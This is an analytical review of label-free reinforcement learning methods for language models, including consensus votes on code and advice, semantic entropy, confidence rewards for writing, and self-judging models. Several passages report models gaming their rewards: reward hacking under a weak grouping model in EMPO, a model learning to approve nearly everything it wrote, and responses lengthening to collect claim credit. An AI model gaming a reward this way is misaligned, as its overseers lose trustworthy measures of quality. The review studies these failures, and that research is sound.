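*Coding Triangle* (2025) found that when a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs for its tests, its programs passed them more often than the true tests, by up to 40%. When correct solutions supplied the outputs instead, the excess was at most 5%. *Coding Triangle* attributes the problem to tests that miss edge cases, but this difference suggests that wrong expected outputs contribute more.

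Software engineers studied shared errors long before language models, because some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program and take a vote. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of voting on programs written by twelve models for 224 contest-style problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. Consensus training also draws every rollout from a single model, the one being trained.

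Voting can still help when programs fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran 48 programs written by various coding agents on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Yet a vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

### From contest problems to scientific code

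None of the four methods has been tested on SciCode or any similar set of research problems. The closest result is on DS-1000, a benchmark of everyday data-science tasks. ERPO raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy there from 22.7% to 27.4%, and ordinary GRPO with the same reward raised it to 23.8%. Data-science code often returns arrays, but it rarely involves a long simulation or a choice between physical models.

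Contest programs usually print whole numbers or short strings, which a computer can compare exactly. But two correct simulations of heat flow may print 341.27 and 341.31 because one uses a finer grid. An exact vote treats these as different answers, so the vote needs a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, though, outputs don't always fall into separate groups, since 1.04 matches both 1.00 and 1.08, which don't match each other. Launer and colleagues' score could still work, because it compares programs in pairs, but the probe-consensus reward counts identical outputs and would need a new definition. A tolerance wide enough to cover differences between grids may also accept a program with a small error in its physics.

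Small rounding differences can lead to large differences in output if a program makes a decision based on them. If one program calculates a temperature of 99.9999999 degrees and another 100.0000001, only the second may treat the water as boiling. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that nothing can guarantee consistent results when programs compare numbers of finite precision. Ron and colleagues gave every agent the same function for comparing real numbers, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

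Random simulations need another kind of comparison. In SciCode's tests, Hu and colleagues found 22 defects that involved dependence on particular random numbers. For a simulation of helium, they replaced the exact comparison with a check that the average energy was close to the known value. A vote has no known value to check against, so it would have to compare averages from many runs and allow for their statistical error.

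The inputs are also harder to write. Contest problems state the permitted range of every input, but a physics problem may not mention that a mass can't be negative or that a large time step makes a sound method unstable. Functional majority voting discards programs that crash on any input, so it would discard a program that correctly rejects a negative mass and keep one that returns a meaningless number. Even valid inputs can be uninformative. One SciCode test used a starting vector that read the same forwards and backwards, and this symmetry made the calculation break down before the later steps the test should have covered.

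Computing time would also limit the method. Xu and colleagues' settings imply at least 2,560 runs per step (16 problems, 16 programs per problem and at least ten inputs per program), or 384,000 over 150 steps. If each run took a minute, the total would be about 267 days on one processor, or about six and a half hours on a thousand. Simulations that take an hour each would need 60 times as long. Even on contest problems, running programs and mutants took 83% of ZeroCoder's training time. Grouping programs by syntax tree would avoid running them, but scientific programs are long, so two of them will seldom have identical trees.

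The most serious obstacle is a scientific mistake that all the programs share. In one SciCode problem, about light scattering from layers of electrons, the models Hu and colleagues examined used a momentum transfer of k instead of the correct 2k. If all of a model's rollouts contain that error, their outputs will agree on every input, however carefully someone chooses the inputs and the tolerance. *BenchEvolver* (2026), which generates new SciCode-style tasks, warns that a model checking its own solutions may miss the same numerical problems the solutions miss.

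A model may also be poor at finding such errors in its own code. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had one model write solutions to SciCode steps, then asked it and a model from another company to find the faulty ones. In the better of two set-ups, the other company's model flagged 72.8% of faulty solutions and 36.0% of correct ones. The original model flagged about 26% and 18%, so it barely distinguished them. The comparison is imperfect because the two models also used different sampling settings, and SciCode's own defects may have mislabelled some correct solutions.

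Science offers some checks that don't depend on agreement. Energy should stay constant in a closed system, and a simulation should settle towards one answer as its grid gets finer. Hu and colleagues describe a sign error in one of SciCode's reference answers that made a matrix violate a basic mathematical property. A program could test for that property without knowing the right answer. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of engineering simulations, concludes that scientific agents need an external check whose expected results are independently justified. Such checks would add outside information about correctness to a consensus reward, but someone who understands the science would have to choose them for each problem.

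## Can free-form answers vote when no two are worded alike?

Voting on free-form answers, such as letters of advice, requires a way to tell whether they agree, since a computer can't run them and compare the outputs as it can with programs. Researchers have tried grouping answers by meaning, measuring how similar they are, and counting the individual claims they make. Counting claims has worked best on long answers. It gave between about half and two thirds of the improvement that an outside judge with official scoring criteria gave, although it ignores whatever most of the responses leave out.

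### Entropy over meanings

The idea of grouping by meaning comes from research on detecting unreliable answers. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) defined semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning and ignores differences in wording. Computing it takes three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. A smaller model groups the answers that entail each other, which means that a reader who knew the question could infer each from the other.
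3. A program adds up the probability p(c) of the answers in each group c and computes −Σ p(c) log p(c).

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Ordinary entropy over these three texts is 0.94. If we group the first two, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task, with ten sentence-length answers per question. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning, so grouping answers by meaning does remove noise. But all the answers to a question share one semantic entropy, so it can't rank rollouts to the same prompt, which a GRPO reward must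 do.

### Group size as a reward

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO) in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*. Despite its name, EMPO uses a consensus reward. It samples G rollouts, groups them by meaning, and gives each one a reward equal to its group's share of the rollouts. If twelve rollouts form groups of six, four and two, their rewards are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, which GRPO converts into advantages of +0.89, −0.45 and −1.79. A majority vote would have given the largest group an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so EMPO penalizes a close second less. The average reward across all G rollouts is Σ p(c)², where p(c) is the share in group c, and it is highest when every answer means the same thing.

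EMPO also skips prompts whose semantic entropy is very high or very low. The upper limit filters out questions that the model will probably get wrong, which Farquhar and colleagues showed semantic entropy can identify.

For the free-form experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 base models on 18,000 questions from physics, economics and other subjects, with 12 rollouts per question. The model reasoned and then put its final answer in a box. These answers might be a matrix or a few lines of text, so exact matching would often have failed, and a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters compared only the boxed answers instead. EMPO therefore still depends on answer extraction. Zhang and colleagues also used reference answers to choose the questions. They kept only questions with a reference answer shorter than 129 characters and dropped any that contained the word "prove" or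 "proof", so the training set would not have included tasks such as writing a letter of advice.

The main test was MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.8 | 32.1 | 32.7 |
| No training, five worked examples in the prompt | 35.3 | 46.8 | 51.4 |
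| EMPO | 34.1 | 50.1 | 58.8 |
| GRPO with correct answers | 35.2 | 54.5 | 59.6 |

Much of the 7B model's headline gain, from 32.1% to 50.1%, probably came from learning to answer in the expected form. The 3B model started at 6.8%, which is worse than guessing among ten options, and five worked examples in the prompt fixed most of the problem without any training. Compared with those prompted scores, EMPO added 3.3 points for the 7B model and 7.4 for the 14B model, but lowered the 3B model's score by 1.2. EMPO came within five points of GRPO with correct answers on every model, which is impressive for a method that didn't use them. But the answers on a multiple-choice test are letters, so these scores don't measure whether the models' free-form answers became more accurate.

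*SARL* later tested EMPO on open-ended prompts, training Qwen3-4B on 3,294 requests for creative writing, planning, advice and similar help. The model's overall score fell from 29.9 to 29.2 on WildBench, which uses a language model to grade answers to real user requests. Its creative writing score didn't change, and its score for information and advice fell from 48.7 to 45.7. The test shows no benefit from EMPO, but it is only weak evidence of harm because the developers of a competing method ran it on a single model.

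### When the grouping is wrong

Kuhn and colleagues checked their grouping model by labelling 300 answers by hand. It was 92.7% accurate on trivia questions and 95.5% accurate on questions about a passage. At 92.7%, it would misjudge about five of the 66 pairs among twelve answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared groups made by two-way entailment with groups made by human raters. Agreement ranged from 0.61 to 0.89 (1 is a perfect match), depending on the measure and on which model judged entailment.

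One kind of error separates answers that mean the same thing. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) shows that strict two-way entailment can separate two correct descriptions of heating ice because they give the details in a different order. Farquhar and colleagues found that their method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" when the question only asked when a television service had launched. Such splits can reverse a vote. If seven of twelve rollouts give the right advice and the other five share a mistake, the mistake wins when the grouping model divides the seven into groups of three, two and two.

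The opposite error is grouping different answers together, and training can exploit it. Zhang and colleagues first used a 300-million-parameter grouping model and ran into frequent reward hacking, where the reward rises but the answers don't improve. They don't describe what the trained model wrote, but it may have given vague answers, which a weak grouping model might accept as equivalent to almost anything. Switching to the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved the problem. That model had learned from labelled examples to tell whether two answers match, so EMPO uses some outside knowledge, though none about which answer is right.

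### Voting by similarity

Translations have no final answer to extract, and two good ones seldom entail each other exactly. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces strict grouping with a similarity score. The method samples 64 responses and converts each into a vector that represents its meaning. It discards outliers, then scores each remaining response by its average similarity to the others. The model is then trained to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one, using direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

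Jiang and colleagues also trained the same models with the entropy of the whole response as the measure of quality, which allows a direct comparison of confidence and consensus on free text. The table gives average BLEU scores for translation into English from four languages. BLEU measures word overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before training | Low entropy preferred | Typical response preferred |
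|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 15.1 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| Qwen-3B | 18.2 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 17.9 | 13.4 | 20.0 |
| Llama-1B | 3.6 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3B | 7.1 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama-8B | 21.9 | 10.9 | 22.3 |

Training on consensus improved every model, though Llama-8B only slightly. Training on entropy worked well for some of the smaller models but badly damaged the two largest, and Llama-8B's score on German fell from 20.2 to zero. As a control, Jiang and colleagues reversed the training pairs, labeling the least typical response as the better one. This nearly always left the model worse than before training, so the gains came from the vote.

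Some of the gain may be specific to translation. A typical translation shares many words with other translations, including the reference, so it tends to get a higher BLEU score. However, a separate model that grades translations without a reference gave mostly similar results. How the vectors are computed also matters for weak models. With one alternative method, Llama-1B gained nothing on average. For advice, both similarity scores and counts of shared words can miss a single "not" that reverses the meaning.

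### Two votes on medical and scientific answers

The most direct test of voting on long answers is *SERPO*, by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026). They built two voting rewards as baselines for their own method. The training prompts came from HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. Training ran for 30 passes over the prompts and used no rubrics or grades. GPT-5.1 then graded new responses to the same prompts using the benchmarks' official rubrics.

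Both votes use 16 rollouts and a frozen copy of the initial model. In the response vote, the frozen copy summarises each response's main recommendation in at most 15 words. A program then puts two summaries in the same group if at least half of the distinct words across the two appear in both. Responses in the largest group get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

This is a crude test of meaning. "Contact your obstetrician today for a blood pressure check" and "See your obstetrician today to have your blood pressure checked" share 5 of 13 distinct words, so the test puts them in different groups. "Stop taking the drug today" and "Do not stop taking the drug today" share 5 of 7, so they count as agreeing.

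The claim vote looks inside each response:

1. The assistant breaks each response into at most 12 short claims, such as facts, recommendations and warnings.
2. A program pools the claims, removes exact duplicates and keeps up to 40.
3. The assistant reads each response again and marks which of the pooled claims it supports.
4. Claims that at least 8 of the 16 responses support become the consensus.
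5. Each response earns the share of consensus claims that it supports.

Partial agreement therefore counts, and since the assistant matches claims to responses by meaning, two responses can word the same warning differently. These are the scores out of 100:

| Training | HealthBench, Qwen3-4B | HealthBench, Qwen3.5-9B | ResearchQA, Qwen3-4B | ResearchQA, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 68.6 |
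| Response vote | 34.3 | 53.8 | 57.9 | 67.4 |
| Claim vote | 43.7 | 60.9 | 69.4 | 79.5 |
| SERPO | 49.8 | 65.3 | 77.6 | 83.2 |
| Outside judge with official rubric | 56.1 | 68.4 | 82.7 | 90.2 |

The response vote made a clear difference in only one of the four cases. The claim vote raised every score by 11 to 16 points. That is 48% to 68% of the gain from training with an outside judge, a larger model that scored the rollouts with the official rubric. Wang and colleagues ran no entropy or self-certainty baseline, so these results don't show how a pure confidence reward would do on the same prompts.

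The claim vote's gains hardly carried over to exams. After training on HealthBench, both models scored 0.2 points lower on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam. Their advice met many more of the graders' criteria, but they got no better at medical questions that have a definite answer. They may mostly have learned to cover more points in their answers. After training on HealthBench alone, the 4B model's score on ResearchQA rose from 57.3 to 62.6, although the two benchmarks have little in common apart from long answers and rubrics.

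The 4B model's average response length also grew by 79% to 120% during training with the two votes, approaching 2,000 tokens. Under the claim vote, a response never loses credit for an extra claim, so longer responses are safer. This can't fully explain the growth, because the response vote has no such incentive.

### Scoring by criteria the model wrote

SERPO itself replaces the vote with a rubric that the initial model writes for each prompt. One frozen copy of that model writes the criteria, and another applies them to eight rollouts from the model in training. The judge first cites evidence from the response and then writes "true" or "false". Its score is

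q = P(true) / (P(true) + P(false))

where the probabilities are those the judge gives to the two words. If "true" has a probability of 0.6 and "false" has 0.2, the response scores 0.75 on that criterion. For criteria that describe a harmful mistake, the score is 1 − q. The reward is a weighted average over all the criteria.

The criteria change during training. SERPO stores a good, a middling and a bad response from each visit to a prompt, and at every third visit it generates new criteria to explain the differences. A criterion gets more weight if it separates the stored responses and ranks them in the same order as before. In Wang and colleagues' example, a woman in her third trimester has headaches that won't go away. The good response recommends a same-day assessment with checks of blood pressure and urine protein, because persistent headaches can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous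 complication. The middling one suggests rest, water and contacting a clinician if the headaches persist. Once most responses mentioned a clinician, the rubric began to include urgency and specific warning signs.

This reward measures how confident a judge is in its verdict on a response and ignores the probability the model assigns to that response, so it isn't strictly a confidence reward. But the judge is the same model before training, so almost all the information still comes from the model itself. Freezing the judge prevents the failure that Dash and colleagues saw, where a model learned to approve nearly everything it wrote. When Wang and colleagues trained the judge as well, the 4B model's HealthBench score was 43.2 instead of 49.8. Replacing probabilities with true-or-false verdicts gave 46.7, and keeping the first set of criteria throughout gave 43.5, no better than the claim vote.

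There are two reasons for caution. First, the rubric's own scores determine which responses are labeled "good" and "bad", and new criteria gain weight by agreeing with those labels. If the first rubric omits a danger and ranks a response too highly, a later criterion that penalizes the danger will get almost no weight, because it would reverse that ranking. Second, Wang and colleagues wrote separate instructions for the two benchmarks. For ResearchQA, they told the model to look for citations of key papers when a question calls for them, which is a hint about what makes a good answer there.

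### When every response leaves out the same thing

The main objection to all of this is that responses from one model tend to share their mistakes. A standard formula shows how much that weakens a vote. If the errors of n voters have an average correlation of ρ, the vote varies as much as one among

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, notes that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth only 2.6 votes. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that the number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 a thousand voters are worth about ten.

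Rollouts to a single prompt are independent draws, so the correlation appears only across prompts, with nearly all rollouts right on some prompts and nearly all wrong on others. *Odds Law* proves that a vote between two answers keeps some error however many voters are added. This is another form of Bay and Yearick's modal ceiling.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that errors across samples must be closer to independent than to fully correlated because voting raised one model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 17.9 points. This is a fair point about wrong numbers, since a calculation can go wrong in many ways and each tends to give a different result. It doesn't apply to omissions, because every response that fails to mention a blood pressure check has left out the same thing, whatever the reason.

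If the model recommends the blood pressure check in 30% of its responses, the check has about a 7% chance of appearing in at least 8 of 16 responses and so winning the claim vote. In the other 93% of votes, the most important advice gets no reward. The claim vote doesn't penalize that advice, whereas a majority vote on final answers would penalize a rare correct answer. A claim that appears in 70% of responses reaches the consensus 97% of the time, so common advice such as rest and water becomes nearly universal.

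Wang and colleagues' headache case is a single chosen example, and none of the studies here measures how often a model's long answers share an omission. The numerical evidence comes from tasks where a program can count the answers, and it suggests that small changes don't remove shared errors. *Model Capability Dominates* tried giving each attempt a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, and found it didn't help.

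Some methods try to discount a bad consensus. RESTRAIN, according to *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026), penalises agreement that looks spurious. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, weight each vote by the model's confidence in its reasoning steps, which can let a correct minority answer win. However, their method needs extracted answers, and they tested it only in mathematics.

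Another approach is to let other models vote. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) fine-tuned models on solutions that matched either their own majority or a consensus of different models, and the consensus helped slightly more on average. A 7B model gained 9.0, 3.7 and 3.3 points on three benchmarks with its own majority, and 8.5, 5.7 and 2.7 points with the other models' consensus. A 1.5B model gained 1.5 points on one benchmark with its own majority and 4.5 with the other models' consensus, but scored worse on the other two benchmarks either way.

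Voting across different models doesn't help more partly because different models also make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Chance explains part of this, since there are only a few wrong options. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which used votes from 28 models on four tasks, likewise concludes that shared errors leave some error that adding more models can't remove.

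In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) avoid voting by rewarding a response for being probable under a second model, and they extend this to open-ended instructions. They argue that the model in training can't raise this reward just by agreeing with itself. But if the usual advice about rest and water is also probable under the second model, a response that leaves out the blood pressure check will score high.

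SERPO handles omissions better, because a criterion can reward something that only one response in eight contains. This works if the initial model can identify good advice that it seldom gives. SERPO beat the claim vote by 4 to 8 points in all four comparisons, which suggests that the model often can. SERPO still finished 3 to 7 points behind the outside judge, and part of that gap may be because the initial model failed to identify some advice as important even when a response contained it.

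## What happens where quality is a matter of judgement?

Unlike medical advice, a short story can't be right or wrong, and readers will disagree about how good it is. Researchers usually measure the quality of such writing by asking another language model to score it or pick the better of two texts. By that measure, rewarding models for their own confidence has slightly improved long-form writing in models that had already learned from good examples, but it did not improve writing in a test without such examples.

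A judge's preference is reasonable evidence that a story is good, but much weaker evidence that a summary or a factual answer is correct, because a text can be well written and false.

### Why a confidence reward makes writing trite

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, tested confidence training directly on writing. They fine-tuned a model on examples of good writing and froze a copy, which they call the specialist. During reinforcement learning, the specialist scored each response by the average log-probability it assigned to the response's tokens.

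They prove that the best policy under this reward always picks the likeliest token. At a single position, with the preceding text fixed, the expected reward is

Σᵥ π(v) · log πₛ(v)

where π(v) is the probability that the model in training gives to token v, and πₛ(v) is the specialist's probability for it. This is a weighted average of log-probabilities, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. The model therefore earns the most by putting all its probability on the specialist's favourite token.

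Suppose a story contains the words "The keeper's face was", and the specialist continues with "old" half the time, "weathered" 30% of the time and "tired" 20% of the time. A model that writes the three words in those proportions gets an average reward of −1.03, while one that always writes "old" gets −0.69. The proof leaves out the KL penalty, but Wang and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.001.

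They call the result triviality bias. The model drifts towards common phrases, and its writing loses variety and content. Their correction adds a bonus to the reward:

r = log πₛ + k · (1 − πₛ)^λ · log(πₛ / π_b)

Here π_b is the probability from the same model before it was fine-tuned on good writing, k is 3 and λ is 2. The logarithm at the end is positive for tokens that the fine-tuning made more likely. The factor (1 − πₛ)^λ is close to zero when the specialist gives a token a probability near 1, so predictable tokens get almost no bonus.

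| Next word | Before fine-tuning | Specialist | Plain confidence reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.95 |
| weathered | 0.10 | 0.30 | −1.20 | +0.41 |
| tired | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.61 | −1.61 |

The correction gives "weathered" the highest score. But the corrected reward also gives each token a fixed score, so the proof applies to it too, and the best policy would now write "weathered" every time. Entropy still fell in the training runs, though more slowly than without the correction.

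The bonus also isn't a measure of confidence, because it rewards whatever the example texts made more likely and so includes information from outside the model about what good writing looks like.

### Scores from two model judges

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 writing samples. They used half of the samples for fine-tuning and took prompts from the other half for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. LongBench-Write tests how well models write very long texts. HelloBench has one part with open questions and another with tasks such as continuing a story. WritingBench covers six fields, from finance to literature.

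| Training | LongBench-Write | HelloBench, open questions | HelloBench, text generation | WritingBench, average | WritingBench, literature and arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 72.0 | 76.3 | 57.7 | 54.0 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 83.1 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 68.0 | 63.1 |
| Then plain confidence | 84.5 | 79.0 | 84.7 | 70.0 | 64.6 |
| Or corrected confidence | 86.3 | 81.1 | 86.4 | 71.5 | 67.8 |

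Training on plain confidence raised every score except text generation, which fell from 85.8 to 84.7. But most of the overall improvement came from fine-tuning on the examples. On LongBench-Write, fine-tuning added 8.4 points, plain confidence another 1.4, and the correction a further 1.8. Confidence added more than fine-tuning only on open questions.

The drop in text generation may be noise. Wang and colleagues also trained DeepWriter-8B, a model that other researchers had already fine-tuned for writing. Training it on plain confidence raised its text generation score from 85.7 to 86.9, slightly above the 86.2 it reached with the correction. This time the score for literature and arts fell, from 70.6 to 69.6, while training with the correction raised it to 74.2. This fits their explanation better than the drop in text generation does, because trite phrasing should do the most harm in literary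 writing.

A separate, more direct check suggests that a model's confidence in a sentence indicates almost nothing about how good the sentence is. Three commercial models acted as judges and picked out the best sentences in 10,000 texts, and Wang and colleagues compared the rewards of those sentences with the rest. With plain confidence as the reward, the judges' choices averaged −1.11 and the other sentences −1.08, so the choices scored slightly lower. Wang and colleagues also ranked the sentences in each text by reward and took as many from the top as the judges had picked. Ranking by plain confidence found 20.7% of the judges' choices, and ranking by the corrected reward found 35.8%. Choosing at random would find about 25% if the two examples they print are typical, since the judges picked 5 of 19 lines in one and 5 of 20 in the other.

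Plain confidence may have raised most scores by removing awkward or incoherent passages, which are also improbable, without making the best passages any better, much as mild sharpening did in the drug advice example.

All of these scores come from model judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded LongBench-Write and WritingBench, and GPT-4o graded HelloBench. The scores show how two commercial models rated the texts, but not whether the facts in a text on finance or law were correct.

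The training wasn't label-free either. It used fine-tuning examples, and Wang and colleagues also added the dataset's reference response to each group of eight rollouts to raise the average that the rollouts had to beat. That works only if the specialist scores the reference above the rollouts, which is doubtful because a model often assigns higher probability to its own writing than to someone else's. Removing the reference lowered the LongBench-Write score only from 86.3 to 85.7, so the fine-tuning examples probably mattered more.

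### Confidence training without the examples

In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with baselines that included RLSC, a confidence-training method. They trained Qwen3-8B with RLSC, without example texts, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday requests. A GPT-4 model compares each response with one from GPT-4-turbo, and the main score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for response length.

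RLSC left that score almost unchanged, moving it from 52.4% to 52.1%. The responses became about a third shorter, and the unadjusted win rate fell from 55.1% to 51.8%. On news summaries, Ou and colleagues' own method had a win rate of 86% against RLSC but only 63% against the untrained model, which suggests that RLSC made the summaries worse. On story writing, Ou and colleagues couldn't get RLSC to train properly even after extensive tuning.

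They argue that sharpening conflicts with diverse and creative responses. That may explain the stories, but a news summary needs little creativity. The result also comes from a competitor's test, on one model, of a method designed for mathematics. Still, the test is closer to real label-free training than the writing experiment above, and it provides no evidence that confidence alone improves open-ended text.

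### Predicting one person's values

A question about values can have a correct answer if it concerns a particular person. Agarwal and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct statements known to describe an individual and asked whether that person would identify with a new one. They scored the answers for accuracy rather than by a judge's taste.

The model was right 65.9% of the time before training, 66.0% after either entropy fine-tuning or training with the token-entropy reward, and 66.3% after training with the sequence log-probability reward. Agarwal and colleagues think the model's confidence reflects coarse values it picked up in pretraining. If it has learned that people who value tradition usually want large families, it may confidently predict the same of someone who values tradition and wants no children, and training it on that confidence would strengthen the stereotype.

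This explanation is plausible but untested. The comparison didn't include a run trained on labels, so it doesn't show how much a 7B model could have learned about the task from any kind of training. Confidence training also did no harm here, though it would have if the model's most confident predictions had been mostly wrong.

### Sharpened sampling without training

Some evidence is more favourable to sharpening. Karan and Du, whose proof separated whole-response sharpening from low temperature, also built a method that samples from the sharpened distribution without training the model. It raises the probability of each complete response to the power α = 4. Computing that distribution exactly would mean adding up every possible response, so they approximate it:

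1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. A program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the two versions and accepts the rewrite with probability min(1, (p′/p)⁴ · q/q′). Here p and p′ are the model's probabilities for the old and new versions, and q and q′ are the probabilities of proposing each one from the other.
4. After ten attempts, the model moves on to the next block.

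If both versions are equally likely to be proposed, the method always accepts a rewrite that is more probable than the current text, and has a 1 in 16 chance of accepting one that is half as probable. On mathematics problems, it generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Karan and Du tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0 as an example of a task that can't be verified. The table gives length-adjusted win rates as percentages. The last column is for models trained with GRPO on mathematics problems with answers.

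| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened sampling | GRPO on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.61 | 2.09 | 2.88 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.05 | 5.29 | 8.59 | 7.62 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 14.82 | 18.15 | 17.65 | 16.74 |

Sharpened sampling raised all three models' AlpacaEval scores by 1.3 to 2.8 points, while the same method added 11 to 25 points on MATH-500. If we treat the AlpacaEval results as independent wins and losses on 805 prompts, each gain is between one and two standard errors. For Phi-3.5, lowering the temperature did better with a fraction of the compute. Karan and Du also used a higher proposal temperature on AlpacaEval than elsewhere because it improved the score, so their choice of setting depended partly on the judge's verdicts.

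These scores measure GPT-4-turbo's preferences, and a response can win for reasons unrelated to correctness. Training on mathematics problems also raised all three scores, although those problems don't involve recommending films or writing emails. Some of the improvement may come from responses that stay on topic and end where they should.

Even on mathematics, the method doesn't always help. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base and found no gain on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, where accuracy was 10.0% with and without it. On the 30 problems from 2025, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 13.8%, but greedy decoding nearly matched that result. Across the AIME problems, the share of responses that ended in repeated text, which is easy for the model to predict, rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

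Karan and Du say that maximising probability outright isn't necessarily best, and accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at a moderate α. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) also found that picking the most probable of 32 responses was consistently worse than sampling from the sharpened distribution.

### A model that judges its own answers

SERL, the method that Ou and colleagues developed, uses the model's verdicts as the reward instead of its token probabilities. SERPO, described in the previous section, had a model score responses against a rubric it had written. SERL has the model compare them in pairs:

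1. The model writes four responses to a prompt, which makes six pairs.
2. It judges each pair four times, with the order of the two responses swapped in half of the judgements.
3. Each response earns a reward based on how often it wins. Only pairs of similar length count, and a win by the shorter response counts for more.
4. Each judgement earns a reward if it agrees with the overall ranking of the four responses.

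The last step trains the judge to be consistent by applying a consensus reward to its verdicts. Without the swapping, the judge came to prefer whichever response it read second. Without the length rule, summaries grew from about 600 tokens to more than 1,000 within a few iterations.

SERL raised Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 52.4% to 59.9%, by far the largest gain from any of the self-training methods in the comparison. With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained model's win rate against the untrained one was 62.8% on news summaries and 61.5% on stories (50% means no difference).

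Those last two figures depend on GPT-4o's verdicts, which were often inconsistent. GPT-4o read each pair of texts in both orders, and Ou and colleagues counted a tie when its verdict changed with the order. On stories, this happened in 213 of 300 comparisons (71%). The trained model won 78 of the remaining comparisons and lost 9.

SERL's training also had some outside help, from criteria that people had written. The instructions for judging summaries listed factuality, conciseness, objectivity and helpfulness, and those for stories included a creative writing rubric drawn from research on teaching. The sample verdicts from GPT-4o, the final judge, follow the same criteria, so SERL trained the model to satisfy the criteria used in its final evaluation.

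A summary can be checked against its article as well as judged by preference. In one printed example, the winning summary of a football match says that a player "was criticized for perceived dives". The article describes only one alleged dive, yet GPT-4o called the summary accurate. A win in these comparisons therefore doesn't guarantee correctness, though one example can't show how common such errors are.

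### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a model's confidence to label a whole set of examples at once. The model sees claims such as "response A is more helpful than response B", and their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for the set of true and false labels with the highest score:

U = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

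Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and α is a weight. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which should happen if all the labels follow a single idea, such as helpfulness. But labelling every claim "true" would also make the labels easy to predict. The penalty for contradictions prevents this, because "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The search starts from about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

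The experiments started from Llama 3 models that had only been pretrained. The table gives the percentage of test claims that the fine-tuned models labelled correctly.

| Task | Fine-tuned on trusted labels | Fine-tuned on the model's own labels | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a grade-school problem right? | 78.1 | 77.0 | Correctness |
| Is this answer to a question about a common misconception true? | 92.0 | 90.9 | Correctness |
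| Which of two responses is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 (one human label each) | 68.0 | Agreement with the majority of four people |

The first two rows are the best evidence in this section that confidence can lead to correct judgements without labels, though the model only had to recognise a correct answer, not write one. In the third row, which measures preference, the model predicted the majority's choice slightly better after training on its own labels than after training on individual people's verdicts.

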